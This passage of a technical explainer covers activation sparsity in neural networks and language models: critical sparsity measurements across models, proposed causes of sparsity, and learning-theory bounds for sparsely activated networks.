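The next step is to apply the rule in every layer, test the model, and repeat with other values of $p$. Critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance. The accuracies in the table below are invented, and the single vector stands for the average over all layers and tokens.

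| $p$ | Entries kept | Share set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0% | 80.0% |
| 0.95 | 6 | 25% | 79.9% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 50% | 79.4% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 62.5% | 78.6% |
| 0.70 | 2 | 75% | 75.0% |

The model has to keep an accuracy of at least 79.2%, so its critical sparsity is 50%. Unlike coverage, critical sparsity measures the effect on the model's answers. Coverage can mislead when a few entries are enormous, like the massive activations behind many attention sinks, because these alone may make up most of the total.

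The rule can apply to several vectors in a gated layer. The table shows critical sparsity for three of them, averaged over nine tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

| Model | Hidden activations (gate times values) | Gate only | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 29% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% | 51% |
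| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 37% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 40% | 54% |

Larger models usually tolerate more zeros, but there are exceptions. Qwen2.5 3B reached 71%, more than either Qwen model in the table. Hidden activations tolerate the most zeros. Gate values are a poorer guide to which units can be zeroed, because a unit with a small gate value can still matter if the number it multiplies is large.

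Critical sparsity also varies between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words over several passes, it was 83% on questions about everyday physical tasks but 51% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. Some of this variation may be chance, since a 1% relative drop from 80% accuracy is only eight questions in a thousand. Critical sparsity tended to be higher on easier tasks, but Szatkowski and colleagues found no clear trend.

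In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the smallest 70% of hidden activations by magnitude to zero in every layer of gated models, and perplexity rose by less than 3% in most models. In the layer of Qwen3-8B that they plotted, the activations roughly follow a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak at zero. In an exact Laplace distribution, the smallest 70% of values hold 34% of the total absolute size and 12% of the sum of squares. If the units' output vectors were equally long and at right angles, dropping these values would change the layer's output by about a third of its length. The models apparently tolerate sizeable errors in each layer, so a high critical sparsity doesn't mean that the removed activations were negligible.

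Further training raises the sparsity that a model can tolerate. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 30 billion more tokens while keeping only the 15% to 25% of units with the largest gate values. The models stayed within 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points of the originals on common-sense tests. Without that training, choosing units by gate value did far worse. At 75% sparsity, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.9 points lower than when units were chosen by the values that the gate multiplies, and the training closed this gap. The critical sparsity of a frozen model therefore partly reflects the conditions it was trained under, as does its tolerance for dropped tokens.

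### Why activations become sparse

Activations can become sparse without natural training data, although the data affect how sparse they become. Li and colleagues trained vision Transformers on images with random labels and found that, in each layer, fewer than 10% of units were active. The same was true when they replaced the images with random pixels. When they gave a model an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that it could not memorise them, about 10% to 20% of units in the middle layers were active, still far below the initial 50%.

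They suggest that training itself lowers activations, and prove this for the start of training. Suppose a layer with hidden activations $a_i$ produces the network's output $f = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and the loss is $\tfrac12\|f - y\|^2$. The gradient for an active unit is $v_i \cdot (f - y)$. At initialisation, the vectors $v_i$ are random, independent of one another and of the target $y$, and have mean zero, so the average gradient is

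$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a_i}\right] = a_i\, \mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2 > 0.$$

Random output vectors $v_i$ add only noise, and reducing that noise lowers the loss, so a gradient step tends to shrink every active unit. With ReLU, a unit that reaches zero for some input gets no gradient from that input, so that input can't reactivate it. But this argument holds only for the first step, because afterwards the $v_i$ depend on the labels. It can't explain why activations stay sparse over the rest of training.

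Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, offer an explanation for deep networks throughout training. Gradient descent with small random batches tends to settle in flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss. A simplified calculation shows the link to sparsity. For an input vector $x$, the weights leading into an active ReLU unit have the gradient $g_i x$, where $g_i$ is the gradient on the unit's activation, and the weights leading into an inactive unit have none. If all active units have gradients of the same size $g$, the total squared gradient of these weights is $g^2\|x\|^2$ times the number of active units, so

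$$\text{active units} = \frac{\text{squared gradient of the weights}}{g^2\,\|x\|^2}.$$

Peng and colleagues prove a version in which the numerator is a weighted sum of flatness measures, which are lower for flatter minima. Flatter minima therefore mean fewer active units if the denominator stays the same.

In their measurements, however, the denominator grew faster than the flatness measures, which is why the ratio fell. Because the equation is an identity, it would also hold for a dense network, so the explanation depends on why the ratio falls. Their measurements point more to the growth of $g$ and $\|x\|$ than to flatness. Peng and colleagues also changed the architecture to lower the ratio, and sparsity during inference improved by at least 36% in relative terms. This supports the equation as a practical guide, but the changes included a new activation function, added bias vectors and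 a lower bound on the size of the inputs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

Robustness is another proposed cause of sparsity, since a unit that stays at zero doesn't pass on small disturbances in its input. Peng and colleagues recount that adding random noise to training examples makes networks sparser, but standard training adds no such noise. Li, You and colleagues tested whether sparsity improves robustness by allowing a vision Transformer only 128 active units per layer. Its accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged (74.83% against 74.85%). On images with added Gaussian noise it rose from 39.5% to 42.3%, and after training with 80% random labels it rose from 25.4% to 30.8%. These results don't show that networks become sparse because training favours robustness.

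### Learning theory for sparsely activated networks

Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations*, cite the T5 result and make sparsity a premise. They study networks with $n$ inputs and one layer of $s$ hidden ReLU units:

$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{s} u_j \max(0,\ w_j \cdot x - b_j), \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ units active for every possible } x.$$

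The weights and thresholds are also bounded in size. Even with $k = 1$, where at most one hidden unit is active on each input, such networks can look up an entry in a list. Let the input contain 10 address bits and 1,024 data bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. Each of the 1,024 hidden units matches one address and also reads the data bit stored there. Its input is positive only if the address matches and the bit is $+1$, so no two units are active on the same input. Every unit is still necessary, because each one handles a different address.

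The largest gain is in running time. If every string of $n$ bits is equally likely, an algorithm can learn these networks in time $n^{d}$, where $d$ is polynomial in $k$, $\log n$ and $\log s$. Without the sparsity assumption, the class includes the parity function on $\min(n, s)$ bits, so an algorithm that learns from approximate averages over the data, as many standard methods do, needs a number of queries exponential in $\min(n, s)$.

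Sparsity helps learning because flipping one input bit rarely changes which units are active. The network's output therefore tends to change little after a flip, unlike parity, which changes with every flip. Low-degree polynomials can approximate functions that change this little, and linear regression can find the polynomial.

The guarantee is far from practical. The exponent $d$ grows like $k^8(\log ns)^4$. If $k$, the weight bounds, the permitted error and the theorem's unspecified constants are all 1, $d$ is about 36,000 for a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, but a polynomial of degree 1,000 can already represent any function of 1,000 bits. Under the same assumptions, with as many units as inputs, $d$ is smaller than the number of inputs only above about half a million inputs. At T5's 83 active units, $k^8$ alone is about $2 \times 10^{15}$.

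Sparse activations alone don't make learning easy either. If the inputs can follow any distribution, the same query-based algorithms need a number of queries exponential in $\sqrt n$, even when only one unit is active at a time. The running-time result therefore also assumes that the input bits are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, which is unrealistic for the vectors inside a language model.

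For arbitrary inputs, Awasthi and colleagues instead prove that about $ksn$ examples suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the permitted error, while networks without sparsity need on the order of $s^2$. Sparsity therefore reduces the number of examples only if $s$ is much larger than $kn$. In T5-Base, $s$ is 3,072 hidden units, $n$ is 768 and $kn$ is about 64,000, so the sparse bound is about 20 times larger than $s^2$.

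Awasthi and colleagues conjectured that the factor $n$ was unnecessary. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, prove this up to logarithms. Their result bounds Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels and so how many examples it needs. For $m$ examples, the part of the bound that depends on the weights changes from order $s/\sqrt m$ without sparsity to

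$$\sqrt{\frac{sk}{m}}\,\big(\log 2m\big)^{3/2}.$$

For T5's numbers, replacing $s$ with $\sqrt{sk}$ makes the bound about 6 times smaller, but with a million examples the logarithmic factor is 55. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage for a layer of this size, though a better proof might remove the logarithms.

They also prove that the bound must depend on the number of hidden units $s$. If at most $k$ units are active for each input but different inputs use different ones, the network can contain about $s/k$ separate groups, each fitting its own inputs. T5-Base would have room for 37 such groups. But suppose all the thresholds $b_j$ are zero and at most $k$ units are active for every vector up to a certain length. Apart from boundary cases, each unit with nonzero weights is then active for either $x$ or $-x$, so the network is effectively a small one with at most $2k$ useful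 units. Activation sparsity in real networks is interesting partly because it holds for the data they encounter and not for every possible vector.

### How well the premise fits real networks

The premise that most units are inactive has better support than the sparse-token assumption. Researchers have found mostly inactive units in ReLU networks of many sizes, for both text and images. Although changing a network can't make a language task depend on few tokens, designers can make the network's activations sparse. Li, You and colleagues kept only the 128 largest activations in each layer of a 3-billion-parameter T5, and accuracy fell by about 0.3%.

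The theory still matches real Transformers only loosely. It requires at most $k$ active units on *every* input, whereas 2.7% is an average, and some tokens may use many more. The running-time result of Awasthi and colleagues allows only extremely rare exceptions. The theorems also cover a single layer that learns from fixed inputs, while the layers of a Transformer learn together and change one another's inputs.

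Gated layers fit the premise least well. Strictly, nearly all of their units are active. Gemma 3 27B still needs about a quarter of its units to keep 99% of its performance, so $s/k$ is about 4, compared with 37 in T5. Replacing $s$ with $\sqrt{sk}$ then shrinks the bound by a factor of only 2, before counting logarithmic factors. The premise describes T5 and Nemotron-H well, but most current language models use gated layers.

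Dictionary learning, a method for interpreting networks, relies on the related assumption that each activation vector can be represented as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The hope is that each direction, or feature, corresponds to a recognisable concept. Training usually penalises the use of many features or allows only a fixed number per token, so the resulting sparsity is partly built in and is weak evidence that the network itself works this way. Trained dictionaries also usually contain some dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. Similarly, a few hidden units in T5 were active on around half of all tokens. Some of what a network represents, such as a word's position or the general type of text, may be relevant almost everywhere.

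### Hidden units and relevant tokens

Activation sparsity concerns hidden units per token and the sparse-token assumption concerns tokens per output, so either can hold without the other.

Suppose an attention head averages 1,000 tokens and writes the result into the last token's vector. In the next feed-forward layer, one hidden unit passes on the average and the other 4,095 stay at zero. The activations are 99.98% sparse, but the layer's output depends on all 1,000 tokens.

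Suppose the answer is a copy of one token's vector $x$, which has $d$ entries. A ReLU layer can pass $x$ on unchanged with $2d$ units, two per entry, because $x_i = \max(0, x_i) - \max(0, -x_i)$. One unit in each pair is active unless $x_i$ is zero, so if $x$ has no zero entries, half the layer is active even though the answer depends on only one token.

Experiments also suggest that activation sparsity doesn't reflect how many tokens determine the answer. When Lomeli and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU, the share of exact zeros fell from 95% to almost none, even though the training text was the same and its answers depended on as many words as before. The vision Transformers trained on random pixels and random labels also had sparse activations, although no part of those images was related to the label.

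Awasthi and colleagues' lookup network has both kinds of sparsity. For any address, the output depends on the 10 address bits and one of the 1,024 data bits, and at most one hidden unit is active. The task determines how many bits matter, but the activations are sparse because the network gives each address its own unit. A different network could compute the same function with many units active at once.
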